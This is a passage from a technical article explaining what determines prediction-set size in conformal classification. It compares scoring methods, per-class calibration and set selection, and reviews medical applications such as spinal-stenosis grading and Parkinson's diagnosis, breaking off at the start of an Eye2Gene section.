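Suppose the probabilities for patients A, B and C are exactly right, and two clinics see only these three types of patient. At clinic 1, 60% of patients are like A, 30% like B and 10% like C. Clinic 2 gets more of the hard cases, with 20% like A, 30% like B and 50% like C. The table gives the highest possible coverage for each number of labels.

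| Labels (k) | Patient A | Patient B | Patient C | Clinic 1 | Clinic 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 66.1% | 37.7% |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 78.4% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 88.5% | 71.3% |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 93.1% | 81.9% |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 97.0% | 91.4% |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |

A promise of "four diagnoses and 90% coverage" would hold at clinic 1 but not at clinic 2. No change of score, threshold or classifier could make it hold there, because the table already uses the true probabilities.

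The table also shows why letting the size vary can help. At clinic 1, listing three diagnoses for everyone covers at most 88.5%. If the clinic instead lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.08, patient A gets one, patient B four and patient C six. This raises coverage to 91.3% and lowers the average to 2.4 diagnoses per patient. *Classification Under Ambiguity* (2021) proves in general that, for a given average size, a single cut-off on the true probabilities has the lowest error rate. The drawback is that some patients get six diagnoses.

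Chzhen and colleagues list eight ways to state the goal of set-valued prediction. Some limit the size and minimise the error, others limit the error and minimise the size, and two combine both quantities into one number. None limits both size and error, which makes sense because it may be impossible to meet both limits in a population like clinic 2's.

More informative inputs can raise the limit. If a blood test split the patients who look like C into several clearer types, the top three probabilities would add up to more than 0.54 for many of them. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain*, Zhang and Bates (2026) define a family of information measures based on set size and coverage, and prove that the average reduction in size from an additional input lies approximately between two members of the family. They also prove that a degraded version of an input, such as a blurred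 scan, can't shrink the sets by more than the original on average. Both results allow for errors from an imperfect classifier and a limited calibration set, and in practice these errors can make the degraded input look better than it is. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses Fano's inequality, a classical result that links error rates to uncertainty, to derive a lower bound on set size that grows with the uncertainty that remains about the label once the input is known.

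### What "in advance" can mean

Before calibration, a user knows only that each prediction set will contain between zero and K labels. The one exception is when the calibration set is below the minimum size, because every prediction set then contains all K labels.

After calibration, but before the new patient arrives, the threshold is a known number, and with the basic score this gives an upper limit on the size. Call the threshold q, so that a label needs a probability of at least 1 − q to enter the set. The probabilities add up to 1, so if m labels each have a probability of at least 1 − q, then m(1 − q) can't be more than 1. Therefore no set contains more than

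1/(1 − q)

labels. This holds even if the classifier's probabilities are badly wrong, because softmax makes them add up to 1 anyway.

With the first hospital's threshold of 0.80, the limit is 1/0.20 = 5, so no patient's set can contain all six diagnoses. The second hospital's threshold of 0.95 gives a limit of 20, which doesn't restrict a set drawn from only six diagnoses. That limit would be more useful with 1,000 possible labels.

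The hospital can't pick this limit freely, because it depends on the threshold. Suppose a doctor at the first hospital has time to check only two diagnoses. The threshold must be below 2/3 to rule out sets of three, and the highest calibration score below 2/3 is the 16th, 0.62. Using that score as the threshold gives coverage of 16/20, or 80%. It also raises the cut-off on the probabilities to 0.38, which leaves patient B with an empty set. The hospital would have to accept 80% coverage before seeing the sets, because changing α afterwards generally invalidates the guarantee.

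At this stage the hospital can also find out how large its sets will usually be by running the classifier on last year's records and counting the diagnoses in each set. It doesn't need to know those patients' true diagnoses, because the size of a set depends on the inputs and the threshold.

Once the new patient's record is available as well, the classifier computes the six probabilities and the size is simply a count. If it turns out to be six, the doctor knows exactly how large the set is but can no longer do anything about it within the standard method. (Backward conformal prediction, the method of Gauthier and colleagues, starts from a size limit and lets the coverage vary instead.)

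### Forecasting the size before calibration

Dhillon and colleagues imagine a company that sells a conformal system to many customers. Each customer will calibrate it on their own data, with their own α and number of cases. Customers want to know before buying how large the sets will be. The company could simulate the procedure for every customer, but this would take a lot of labelled data and many runs. Dhillon and colleagues derive a formula that gives the average size directly.

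The size of a set is a count of labels, so its average is the sum of each label's chance of entering:

mean size = Σ P(threshold ≥ score of label y), summed over all K labels.

The threshold is the k-th smallest of the n calibration scores, so for a label with score r, it is at least r exactly when no more than k − 1 of those scores are below r. Let F(r) be the share of the population whose true label has a score below r. If the calibration cases are independent draws from this population, the number of calibration scores below r follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability F(r). The label's chance of entering is therefore

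P(Binomial(n, F(r)) ≤ k − 1).

This gives the expected size for one particular patient. Averaging over patients gives the expected size for the whole population.

The function F is unknown, but it can be estimated from labelled cases. The 19 calibration scores from the first hospital are far too few for a good estimate but enough to show the calculation. Suppose another hospital with similar patients plans to calibrate on 19 of its own cases, again with α = 0.1 and k = 18. For patient B, the top diagnosis has a score of 0.66. Of the 19 known scores, 16 are below this, so F is about 16/19 at that score and the diagnosis has an 83% chance of entering the set. The next two diagnoses have a 61% chance each, and the fourth has a 26% chance. The last two have scores above all 19 known scores, so their estimated chance is zero. Adding these chances gives an expected set size of about 2.3 diagnoses.

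The forecast set size is 1.0 for patient A and 1.6 for patient C, but patient C will almost never get a set of one or two diagnoses. All six of C's diagnoses have scores between 0.81 and 0.85, and no known calibration score lies in that range, so the set will almost always contain all six or none. The forecast of 1.6 is an average over a 26% chance of six diagnoses and a 74% chance of none, so it can be accurate as an average and still be a poor guide to the size of any one set.

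Dhillon and colleagues also compute an interval to show how uncertain a forecast is. A standard inequality limits how far the estimated F can be from the true one. With 90% probability, the estimate is within 3.9 percentage points everywhere if there are 1,000 labelled cases, and within 28 points if there are 19. Shifting the estimate up and down by this margin gives a lower and an upper bound on the mean size. For classification, their proof that the interval works covers only the crude score of 0 or 1. The basic score also requires an estimate of how the wrong labels' scores are distributed, and the proof doesn't account for the error in that estimate.

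They tested the forecasts on ten classification datasets with between 2 and 26 classes, using random forests (classifiers that combine many decision trees) and a target of 90%. They made each forecast from the calibration data alone and compared it with the average set size over 1,000 random splits. With the basic score, the true averages ranged from 0.91 to 1.25 labels, and the forecasts were typically off by 0.01 or less. For eight datasets, the intervals contained the average in every split. The intervals missed it in 44% of splits for one dataset and in all splits for another, where the interval was extremely narrow and the forecast was still right to two decimals. These misses matter little in practice, but they confirm that the intervals for this score have no guarantee.

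The forecasts were nearly as good for a score called APS (adaptive prediction sets), which adds up the probabilities from the top label down to the one in question. On a dataset of handwritten or printed letters with 26 possible labels, the average set contained 2.49 labels and the forecast was off by about 0.05. But the standard deviation of the sizes was 2.63, so many sets were much larger or smaller than the average. Dhillon and colleagues also made forecasts for individual cases, and their spread looked almost identical to the spread from repeated calibration.

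Set sizes under the crude score were hard to forecast on the satellite images. The forecasts were off by 1.07 labels on average, and the typical interval ran from about 1 to 6, which covers every possible outcome. The classifier's accuracy was close to the 90% target, so small differences between splits determined whether every image got one class or six.

Dhillon and colleagues also changed one setting at a time on five of the datasets. With the basic score, lowering α from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the average set size for the letters from 0.97 to 2.29. Doubling the training data instead reduced it slightly, from 0.97 to 0.93. Doubling the calibration data left all five averages the same to two decimal places, although these calibration sets were already large. More calibration cases make the coverage more predictable and the forecast more precise, but a hospital shouldn't expect them to shorten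 its lists.

All these forecasts assume that the company's data come from the same population as the customer's. If the company used data from the first hospital to advise the second, it would expect a threshold near 0.80 and predict sets that are too small. A customer who dislikes an accurate forecast can accept lower coverage, or the company can improve the classifier or add more informative inputs, and then forecast again. But the company can't prescribe the size and also keep the coverage. For example, no product can give clinic 1 sets of at most two diagnoses with 90% coverage, because two diagnoses cover at most 78.4% of its patients.

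## What makes sets large, and how far they can be shrunk

A hospital that wants shorter lists without lowering coverage has to change the classifier, the score, the inputs or the way it calibrates. Which change helps depends on why the lists are long.

### Why sets grow

Part of a prediction set's size comes from the population itself, because some cases are ambiguous for any classifier. MIT EECS's *Making AI models more trustworthy for high-stakes settings* gives the example of a chest X-ray, where a build-up of fluid can look much like a build-up of pus or blood. If the image doesn't distinguish the two conditions, both belong in the set, and only another test can shrink it.

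A weak classifier makes sets larger than that. It gives the true label a low probability more often, which raises the calibration scores and therefore the threshold. Every patient faces the same threshold, so the easy cases can get longer lists too. Shanmugam, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction*, compared three classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their accuracies were 76.1%, 77.4% and 78.3%. At 99% coverage, the average set had 37.8, 33.6 and 29.6 labels respectively, so about two points of accuracy removed eight labels. (These figures use a score called RAPS, explained below.)

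A strict α can enlarge the sets even more. With the weakest of the three classifiers, the average set had 2.5 labels at 90% coverage, 5.6 at 95% and 37.8 at 99%. Going from 90% to 99% means including nine in ten of the true labels that the 90% sets missed. The classifier ranked many of those labels very low, so the threshold has to rise a lot to include them, which also lets in many wrong labels.

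The number of possible labels matters mostly when α is small. Shanmugam and colleagues also used iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of 10,000 species, on which a classifier of the same design was about as accurate (76.4%) as on ImageNet. Its average set was only slightly larger at 90% coverage, with 2.9 labels, but grew to 61.4 labels at 99%. The two collections differ in other ways, but a longer list of labels plausibly leaves more wrong ones below a high threshold.

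Rare classes can be hard to predict without making the sets large. The classifier has seen few examples of them and tends to give them low probabilities even when they are correct, and marginal coverage lets the sets omit most of them. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, show this on photographs of 1,081 plant species, most of them rare. With the basic score and a 90% target, the average set had 1.57 species, but coverage was below 50% for 421 of the species. The sets become large when the user requires them to cover those species too.

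### What separate calibration costs

The usual way to protect a rare disease is to calibrate each class separately, so that each diagnosis has its own threshold, computed from the calibration patients who have it. With α = 0.1, a disease with eight recorded cases falls one short of the minimum, so its threshold is infinite and it enters every patient's set. (*Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) describes the result as a set containing every label, but one infinite threshold only lets in its own class.)

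Suppose a hospital distinguishes 250 diagnoses and has fewer than nine calibration cases for 200 of them. Every patient, including one with an obvious broken wrist, then gets a list of at least 200 diagnoses. Once a disease has nine cases, its threshold is finite, but it equals the highest of the nine scores, so a single patient whose disease the classifier had almost ruled out pushes it close to 1.

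On the plant photographs, separate calibration left no species with coverage below 50%, but the average set contained 780 of the 1,081 species, too many to be useful for identifying a plant. On a collection with 8,142 species, the average set contained 7,430.

One remedy, proposed by Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, is to group classes whose scores have similar distributions and compute one threshold for each group. On four image datasets with up to 1,000 classes, this typically beat existing methods on coverage within classes and on set size. It helps the rarest classes least, because a class with too few cases to place in a group gets a threshold computed from all the calibration cases, much as in the standard method.

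The plant study offers two other compromises. The first replaces each label's probability with the ratio of that probability to the label's frequency. A species with a probability of 0.02 that makes up one in 10,000 photographs has a ratio of 200. A species with a probability of 0.90 that makes up one in 20 has a ratio of 18, so the rare species enters the set before the common one. If the probabilities and frequencies are exactly right, no other method with the same average set size has higher average coverage across species, counting each species equally.

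| Method (plant photographs, 90% target) | Average set size | Species with coverage below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold, basic score | 1.57 | 421 |
| One threshold, probability divided by frequency | 2.57 | 180 |
| Separate threshold for each species | 780 | 0 |

One extra species per list cuts the number of badly covered species by more than half, which seems worthwhile. A botanist can also give endangered species more weight in the ratio, which in the study improved their coverage while making the sets slightly larger.

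The other compromise takes a weighted average of each species' own threshold and the common one, after replacing any infinite threshold with 1. Putting 99% of the weight on the species' own threshold, instead of 100%, reduced the average set from 780 species to 7.6. The effect is large because a threshold of 1 includes a species whatever its probability, while a slightly lower threshold does not. If a species' own threshold is 1 and the common threshold is 0.80, the weighted average is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.998, so the species needs a probability of at least 0.002 to be included. That is enough to exclude hundreds of species with almost no predicted probability. The guaranteed coverage falls from 1 − α to 1 − 2α, or from 90% to 80% for α = 0.1, but actual coverage stayed close to 90% in Ding and colleagues' experiments.

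### Three scores on the same patients

With one threshold for all classes, the choice of score determines how the labels are spread over easy and hard cases. The basic score gives the smallest average set size when the probabilities are right. Sadinle and colleagues proved this with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the best way to test one hypothesis against another. Each label on a list takes up one place and adds its own probability to the coverage, so the way to reach 90% with the fewest places is to add the most probable labels first, whichever patients they belong to, and stop at 90%. This amounts to a single cut-off on the probability. Patient C's set is empty because a place on another patient's list adds more coverage.

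This efficiency comes at the expense of the hard cases. Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, argue that one cut-off on the probabilities often leads to poor coverage for some kinds of cases, even when the probabilities are exactly right. They proposed adaptive prediction sets (APS) to bring coverage closer to the target for every kind of case. To score a label with APS, add up the probabilities of all the labels ranked above it, then add a fraction u of its own probability:

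APS score = (sum of the probabilities ranked above the label) + u × (the label's own probability).

The method draws u at random between 0 and 1 for each case, which keeps the sets from being larger than necessary. Suppose the top label has a probability of 0.6 and the user wants 50% coverage. Always returning that label gives 60% coverage, but returning an empty set one time in six gives exactly 50%.

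Romano and colleagues ran simulations in which they supplied the true probabilities. They found that APS produced slightly larger sets than the basic score but reached the target coverage even in the worst-covered part of the population they could find, where the basic score fell well short.

Regularized adaptive prediction sets (RAPS) add a penalty for labels far down the ranking. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*, define the score as

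RAPS score = APS score + λ × max(0, rank − k_reg).

λ is the size of the penalty, and k_reg is the number of top-ranked labels without a penalty. With k_reg = 2, the third label gets a penalty of λ, the fourth 2λ, and so on. The same penalties apply to the calibration cases, so the guarantee still holds.

The earlier example with 19 calibration patients and α = 0.1 shows how the scores differ. To avoid random numbers, we can fix u at one half for everyone, which doesn't affect the guarantee. Suppose the 18th smallest score, which sets the threshold, comes from the same patient under all three methods, and that the classifier gave this patient's true diagnosis a probability of 0.20 and ranked it third, behind diagnoses with 0.45 and 0.26. The thresholds are then:

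- basic score: 1 − 0.20 = 0.80
- APS: 0.45 + 0.26 + 0.10 = 0.81
- RAPS with k_reg = 2: 0.81 + λ, which is 0.91 for λ = 0.1 and 1.01 for λ = 0.2

Applied to patients A, B and C, they give sets of these sizes.

| Patient | Basic | APS | RAPS, λ = 0.1 | RAPS, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B (0.34, 0.27, 0.22, 0.08, 0.06, 0.03) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
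| C (0.19, 0.18, 0.17, 0.16, 0.15, 0.15) | 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Under APS, the fifth diagnosis of patient C scores 0.70 + 0.075 = 0.775 and enters the set, while the sixth scores 0.925 and doesn't. Patient C now gets a long list, which expresses uncertainty more naturally than an empty one. RAPS shortens this list, but the larger penalty also raises the threshold enough to give patient A a second diagnosis with a probability of only 0.04. Shortening the lists of hard cases loses some coverage, which RAPS recovers by lengthening the lists of easy cases.

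### ImageNet in 2020

APS and RAPS give similar sets with six diagnoses, but their sets differed much more with 1,000 classes. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested nine classifiers that were standard at the time, with a target coverage of 90%. The table shows four of them, along with fixed-size sets whose size was chosen using the calibration data to reach the same coverage.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Average size, fixed | Average size, APS | Average size, RAPS |
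|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 | 79.3% | 2.42 | 19.7 | 2.00 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 3.14 | 12.3 | 2.57 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 5.72 | 16.2 | 4.43 |
| Inception | 69.5% | 6.30 | 89.1 | 5.32 |

The best classifier in the table had larger APS sets than the second best, and Inception's sets were more than five times the size of those from ResNet-18, which was about equally accurate. This happens because a classifier with 1,000 classes gives hundreds of them tiny probabilities, and the order among these is mostly chance. When the true label of a hard image is one of these classes, APS has to include every class ranked above it. The penalty in RAPS makes it rely less on these noisy probabilities.

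That comparison left out the basic score. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (Wang, Sun and Dobriban, 2025) includes it in ImageNet tests at 95% coverage. With an improved ResNet-152 classifier, the average set had 2.27 labels under the basic score and 3.16 under RAPS. With ViT-h-14, a stronger classifier, the averages were 1.29 and 1.38. The basic score kept its advantage even though a real classifier's probabilities are never exactly right, and the choice of score mattered much less with the stronger classifier.

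### Aiming for singletons

Average set size may be the wrong thing to minimise. If a clinic can act at once on a single diagnosis but must call in a specialist for any longer list, going from one diagnosis to two matters much more than going from two to three. Wang and colleagues (ICLR 2026) therefore designed a score that makes sets with more than one label less frequent.

For each case, their method considers the top j labels for every possible j and chooses the j that minimises

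(1 if j > 1, otherwise 0) + λj − η × (sum of the top j probabilities).

The first term is a penalty for including more than one label, λ is the penalty for each label, and η sets the weight on coverage. The set grows as η rises, and a label's score is the value of η at which it enters the set. The usual calibration turns these scores into a threshold. When λ is very large, the method reduces to the basic score. When λ is zero, it returns either the top label or all the labels, because extra labels add no further penalty once the set has more than one.

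Between these extremes, sets still tend to skip the small sizes. For patient B with λ = 0.1, the set jumps from one diagnosis to five when η passes about 2.22. Once the method has incurred the penalty for a second diagnosis, the next three add enough coverage to justify their small extra penalty.

Wang and colleagues chose λ on separate data and compared the result with the basic score at 95% coverage.

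| Data and classifier | Sets with more than one label, basic | Sets with more than one label, new score | Average size, basic | Average size, new score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 46.6% | 37.0% | 2.27 | 2.48 |
| ImageNet, ViT-h-14 | 22.4% | 17.5% | 1.29 | 1.36 |
| Kidney cells, 8 classes | 78.8% | 63.8% | 2.65 | 2.85 |
| Multiple-choice questions, 4 answers | 67.5% | 58.7% | 2.43 | 2.48 |

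On the kidney cells, about one image in seven no longer needs a second look, and the average set grows by only 0.2 labels. But a case whose set shrinks from two or three labels to only the top one can't gain coverage. Since overall coverage stays at 95%, other cases need larger sets to make up for any coverage lost. Consistent with this, the ImageNet results showed slightly more large sets.

With λ = 0, 24.9% of the ImageNet sets from ResNet-152 contained all 1,000 classes and the rest contained at most one, so the average size was 249.

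### Improving the probabilities

Another approach is to try to give the true label a higher rank, without changing the score. Shanmugam and colleagues do this with test-time augmentation, which doesn't require retraining the classifier. They make several versions of each image, for example by flipping it, cropping it or changing its contrast, and run the classifier on all of them. They then combine the outputs using weights learned from 20% of the held-out labelled cases, and calibrate on the other 80%. Keeping the two groups separate preserves the guarantee.

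Augmentation shrank the average RAPS set for the ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet from 37.8 labels to 31.2 at 99% coverage, and from 2.5 to 2.3 at 90%. A mid-sized classifier with augmentation had smaller sets than a larger one without it. The average reduction across the experiments was about 10%, although MIT EECS reports a range of 10% to 30%.

Augmentation corrected the classifier's top answer for only 3% of the sets that shrank. More often it moved the true label up the ranking, say from 200th place to 100th. This doesn't change ordinary accuracy, but it lowers the threshold calculated from the calibration cases. Sets shrank only slightly on a collection of 200 bird species, perhaps because there were only 2,827 images for learning the weights and calibrating. Augmentation also requires running the classifier again for every extra version of an image.

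A more thorough approach is to train the classifier to produce smaller sets. Set size is a count, so it changes in jumps, and ordinary training methods can't minimize it directly. Earlier work replaced the count with a smooth approximation. Jia, Shi and colleagues, in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Training with Provably Controllable Learning Bounds* (AAAI 2026), found that this approximation stayed far from the real set size throughout training. They instead multiply the usual training penalty for each case by the rank the classifier gives its true label, so the penalty for a case whose true label ranks 20th is multiplied by 20.

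They report that sets shrank by 21.38% on average compared with the best competing method in each test. Most of that reduction comes from Caltech-101, where sets shrank by 24% to 72%. Across the eight tests on the other two datasets, the average reduction was about 6%, and in one test the sets grew. On iNaturalist, sets built with the basic score still averaged 67 to 69 labels, compared with 93 to 99 after ordinary training.

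The case for the method rests on these experiments, because the mathematical bound on set size is weak. Jia and colleagues prove that the average set size is at most the average rank of the true label plus K(1 − α + 1/(n+1)), where K is the number of classes. With 100 classes and α = 0.1, the second term alone is more than 90 labels, so the bound would allow sets that are nearly useless.

### A smaller average is not a cap

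All these methods can make sets smaller on average, but a doctor who can check only two diagnoses needs to know how large the largest sets are. In the RAPS experiments on ImageNet, Angelopoulos and colleagues grouped about 20,000 images by set size, using a ResNet-152 classifier, k_reg = 5 and a 90% coverage target. The average set shrank from 11.2 labels without a penalty to 3.9 with λ = 0.01, but about one image in ten still had a set of more than ten labels.

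A heavier penalty can remove the long lists. With λ = 1, the average fell to 2.5 labels and no set had more than six. But that maximum came from the classifier and the calibration data, not from the user. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that, with λ = 1 and a small enough k_reg, RAPS never returns more labels than the smallest top-k set that reaches the required coverage on the calibration cases, so a weaker classifier or a harder population would have given a higher maximum. The shorter lists also reduced coverage on the hard images. The largest sets, with four to six labels, contained the true label only 83% of the time, compared with 93% for the singletons and empty sets together.

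Designing a score around a size limit doesn't cap set size either. Wang and colleagues adapt their score for an organisation with two employees who can each check one label, so only sets of three or more labels are penalised. Without an added penalty for each label, this score gives every case either its top two labels or the complete list. This makes long lists as rare as possible, but some are still needed to reach the required coverage.

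Better probabilities do help with hard cases. In the augmentation study, sets shrank the most for the classes that had the largest ones, though these also had the most room to shrink. An average of 31 labels at 99% coverage still leaves many images with lists too long to be useful. Users can also tune a method to a desired average set size, as Ding and colleagues suggest for their weighted thresholds, but this doesn't fix the size of any individual set, and tuning on the calibration cases technically breaks exchangeability.

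### Picking the smallest of several sets

If a hospital ran the basic score, APS and RAPS side by side and showed the doctor whichever list was shortest, coverage could fall below 90%, even if each method has 90% coverage on its own. A set is sometimes small because it has left out the true label, and choosing the shortest list favors such sets.

Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets*, use coin flips to illustrate how choosing the smallest of several sets can reduce coverage. Suppose each method ignores the patient and returns the full set of labels with probability 90% and an empty set otherwise. Each method has 90% coverage, but the smallest set contains the true label only if none of the sets is empty. With five independent methods, this happens with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%, and with ten, about 35%. Coverage can be even lower when the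 methods depend on each other. If exactly one of ten methods, chosen at random for each patient, returns an empty set, every method still has 90% coverage, but the smallest set is always empty and never contains the true label.

The simplest repair is a Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error probability by the number of methods. With ten methods and a 90% target, each must have 99% coverage. The probability that any of the ten sets misses the true label is then at most 10%, so the smallest set still meets the target. But 99% sets can be very large. On ImageNet, raising coverage from 90% to 99% increased the average RAPS set from 2.5 labels to 37.8, so the smallest of ten such sets may well be larger than an ordinary 90% set.

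Hegazy and colleagues propose a selection rule that favours small sets without always taking the smallest. It limits how much the sizes can influence the choice, a property they call stability. With ten methods, choosing uniformly at random would give each a 10% probability. If the rule may raise this to at most 20%, it minimises the average set size by drawing at random from the five smallest sets. If each method has 95% coverage, the probability that the rule picks a particular method and that method's set misses the true label is at most 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01. Summed over the ten methods, the error probability is at most 10%, however the methods depend on each other.

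In general, if the rule can multiply a method's chance of selection by at most c, the error probability is at most c times α. If c = 1, the rule must ignore the sizes, and if c = 10 with ten methods, it can pick the smallest set every time, so the Bonferroni correction is needed again. Hegazy and colleagues write c as e^η and also allow a small extra term. They prove that their rule gives the smallest expected size of any rule with the same stability, provided the initial chances are suitable.

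Selection is worth the stricter coverage only if the methods do well on different cases. In one example, two predictors each work well on a different half of the population. The sets from either predictor alone were about 30% wider on average than the selected ones, with the same coverage guarantee. If all the methods struggle with the same patients, the stricter coverage enlarges the hospital's sets and selection does little to shrink them.

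For split conformal prediction, a less wasteful repair is to calibrate after selecting. The hospital uses one group of labelled cases to build a rule for choosing a method for each patient. It then applies the rule to a separate calibration set and records, for each case, how the true label's score ranks among the chosen method's calibration scores. These ranks serve as new scores, and the usual position among them gives the threshold. The full 90% guarantee holds because the rule doesn't depend on the calibration cases, though each group of cases is now smaller. This version gave the shortest prediction intervals in the paper's main experiments, but those experiments predicted numbers such as house prices, so we can't infer from them how much it would shorten a list of diagnoses.

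## Large sets in medical diagnosis

The problem with a large set depends on how many diagnoses are possible. If there are only three or four, the set is the full list, which the doctor knew before running the classifier. If there are sixty, a set of fifteen rules out most of them, but the doctor still has to consider the remaining fifteen.

### When the set is the full list

SpineNet is a neural network that grades the narrowing of the spinal canal on MRI scans as normal, mild, moderate or severe. Cina, Monzon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying central canal stenosis prediction uncertainty in SpineNet with conformal prediction*, ran it on scans of 340 patients at a Swiss hospital. Each scan shows up to five levels of the lower spine, for a total of 1,689 levels. They compared four conformal methods over 1,000 random splits of the data, using half for calibration and half for testing each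 time.

At α = 0.05, the rank-based method, which lists the same number of top-ranked grades for everyone, returned all four grades every time, so its coverage was 100%. APS averaged 3.51 grades, which is hardly better than ignoring the scan. Since 16% of the levels were normal, a program that ignored the scan could reach 95% coverage with an average of 3.69 grades by listing all four and leaving out "normal" at random 31% of the time.

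The prediction sets were large mainly because the classifier was inaccurate. SpineNet was trained on scans from other hospitals, and on the scans in this study it correctly graded 95% of the normal levels but only 12% of the mild, 13% of the moderate and 48% of the severe ones. Weighted by how common each grade was, its overall accuracy was about 33%, lower than the 46% it would have achieved by always answering "mild".

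Calibrating each grade separately helped a lot. At α = 0.05, it reduced the average set to 2.87 grades, with coverage of about 95% within every grade. The rarest grade still had well over 100 calibration cases, so the infinite thresholds that rare diseases can cause were not a problem. The improvement probably arose because SpineNet graded 85% of mild cases as normal. Truly normal levels nearly always got a high probability of being normal, so a separate threshold for the normal grade can be strict and exclude that grade from many sets.

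Lowering the target coverage made the sets smaller still. With separate thresholds and a target of 85% (α = 0.15), the average set had 2.13 grades, and more than 60% of the sets had one or two grades. But coverage at the lowest level of the spine was only 77%. The rank-based method did worse at the same α. Its sets typically had three of the four grades, yet they left out "moderate" for about 29% of the moderate cases. None of the four methods uses the order of the grades, so a set can contain normal, mild and severe but not moderate, which is hard for a doctor to interpret.

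More labels don't always avoid the problem. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* used skin images with seven possible conditions, but treatment depends mainly on whether the condition is benign or malignant. When the paper grouped the conditions this way, most of the sets were uninformative. A set of three conditions out of seven is fairly short, but if it contains both melanoma and a harmless mole, the doctor still doesn't know whether to treat.

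### Labels that no expert chose

A prediction set can be much shorter than the full list of classes and still contain labels that don't belong there. Hagos, Suutala and colleagues (2026) looked for such labels in prediction sets for cervical smears from a hospital in rural Kenya (*Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*). Their classifiers sorted small sections of each smear into four classes: negative, low-grade lesion, high-grade lesion and artefact. Four experts independently labelled each of the 438 test images. The majority label served as the true one, and each image also had a list of all the labels that at least one expert had chosen.

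Hagos and colleagues paired each of three classifiers with three scores (the basic one, APS and RAPS). At α = 0.05, coverage ranged from 89% to 98%, and the average set had between 1.60 and 2.47 labels. These results are decent by the usual measures, although the basic score missed the 95% target with all three classifiers. One possible reason is that high-grade lesions made up 9% of the test images but less than 4% of the calibration images.

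The sets did much worse when compared with the experts' lists, matching them exactly for only about a third of the images. At α = 0.05, no expert had chosen between 18% and 37% of the labels in an average set, and the sets left out between 21% and 32% of the labels that experts had chosen. The basic score added the fewest extra labels, and RAPS left out the fewest of the experts' labels. Hagos and colleagues worry that a doctor who knows the set usually contains the true label will take the other labels seriously too.

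An exact match is a very demanding standard, though. The experts often disagreed, with agreement of 0.32, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. A fifth expert might well have chosen some of the "unwanted" labels. Conformal prediction also aims to include one true label, not to reproduce experts' disagreements. The sizes of the sets were more informative than their contents. For 58% to 93% of the images, depending on the classifier and score, the number of labels in the set equalled the number of different labels the experts chose. A larger set was therefore often a fair sign that the image was ambiguous.

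Set size was a poor indicator that an image was of the wrong kind. When Hagos and colleagues gave the three classifiers pictures of bone marrow cells, the prediction sets grew for only one of them.

### A rare diagnosis on almost every list

Parkinson's disease resembles several rarer disorders, which doctors call atypical. In *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records*, Bi, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish Parkinson's from these disorders using the records of 3,434 people in a Canadian research network. Of these people, 83% had Parkinson's, 5% had an atypical disorder and 12% were healthy. The typical record lacked about three quarters of the information the classifier could have used.

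Bi and colleagues calibrated each of the three classes separately, with a target of 95% for the atypical group and 90% for the other two. They tested each person three times, which gave 10,302 predictions. Because they didn't know why so much information was missing, they repeated the analysis under other assumptions, for 21 versions in all. They combined the results in two ways, by including every label that appeared in any of the 21 sets, and by merging the 21 scores for each label into one and calibrating again.

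| Method | Overall coverage | Coverage of atypical group | Average size | Sets with all three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top answer only | 89.3% | 10.3% | 1.00 | 0% |
| Sets from the main classifier | 93.4% | 98.1% | 1.85 | 13.8% |
| All labels from 21 analyses | about 99% | 100% | 2.29 | 31.7% |
| Merged scores from 21 analyses | 90.1% | 96.7% | 1.81 | 9.1% |

The top answer was right for 89% of the predictions, but it identified only 53 of the 513 atypical cases, because Parkinson's disease is nearly always the more likely diagnosis. The prediction sets from the same classifier included the atypical group for 503 of the 513. This helps because a doctor who sees only "Parkinson's disease" has no prompt to consider anything else.

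The 100% coverage in the third row is less impressive than it looks because the atypical group appeared in 97.5% of those sets, whatever the person had. About 60% of the sets contained Parkinson's disease and the atypical group, another 32% contained all three labels, and fewer than 3% were singletons. A doctor who already knows the patient is ill and wants to know which kind of disorder they have would get no help from more than nine sets in ten.

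The sets were largest for the records with the least information. In that group, roughly a quarter of the total, 96.5% of the sets contained all three labels. Bi and colleagues see this as useful because it makes the limits of the record explicit. A doctor can infer from such a set that more information is needed, but not which information, and they didn't estimate how much any particular test would help.

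The results also might not carry over to an ordinary clinic. The typical healthy participant's record lacked 92% of the information, compared with 72% for people with Parkinson's disease, so the gaps may have helped the classifier recognise healthy people. The classifier would lose that clue in a clinic that fills in its forms differently, and the clinic's patients wouldn't be exchangeable with the people in the study.

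### Lists too long to investigate

Inherited retinal diseases are a leading cause of blindness in working-age adults, and patients usually need to know which gene is responsible before they can join a gene therapy trial. Eye2Gene uses 15 neural networks to suggest the gene from retinal scans. In *Next-generation phenotyping of inherited retinal diseases from multimodal imaging with Eye2Gene*, Pontikos, Woof and colleagues (2025) trained it on scans from 2,451 patients at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London to distinguish 63 genes.

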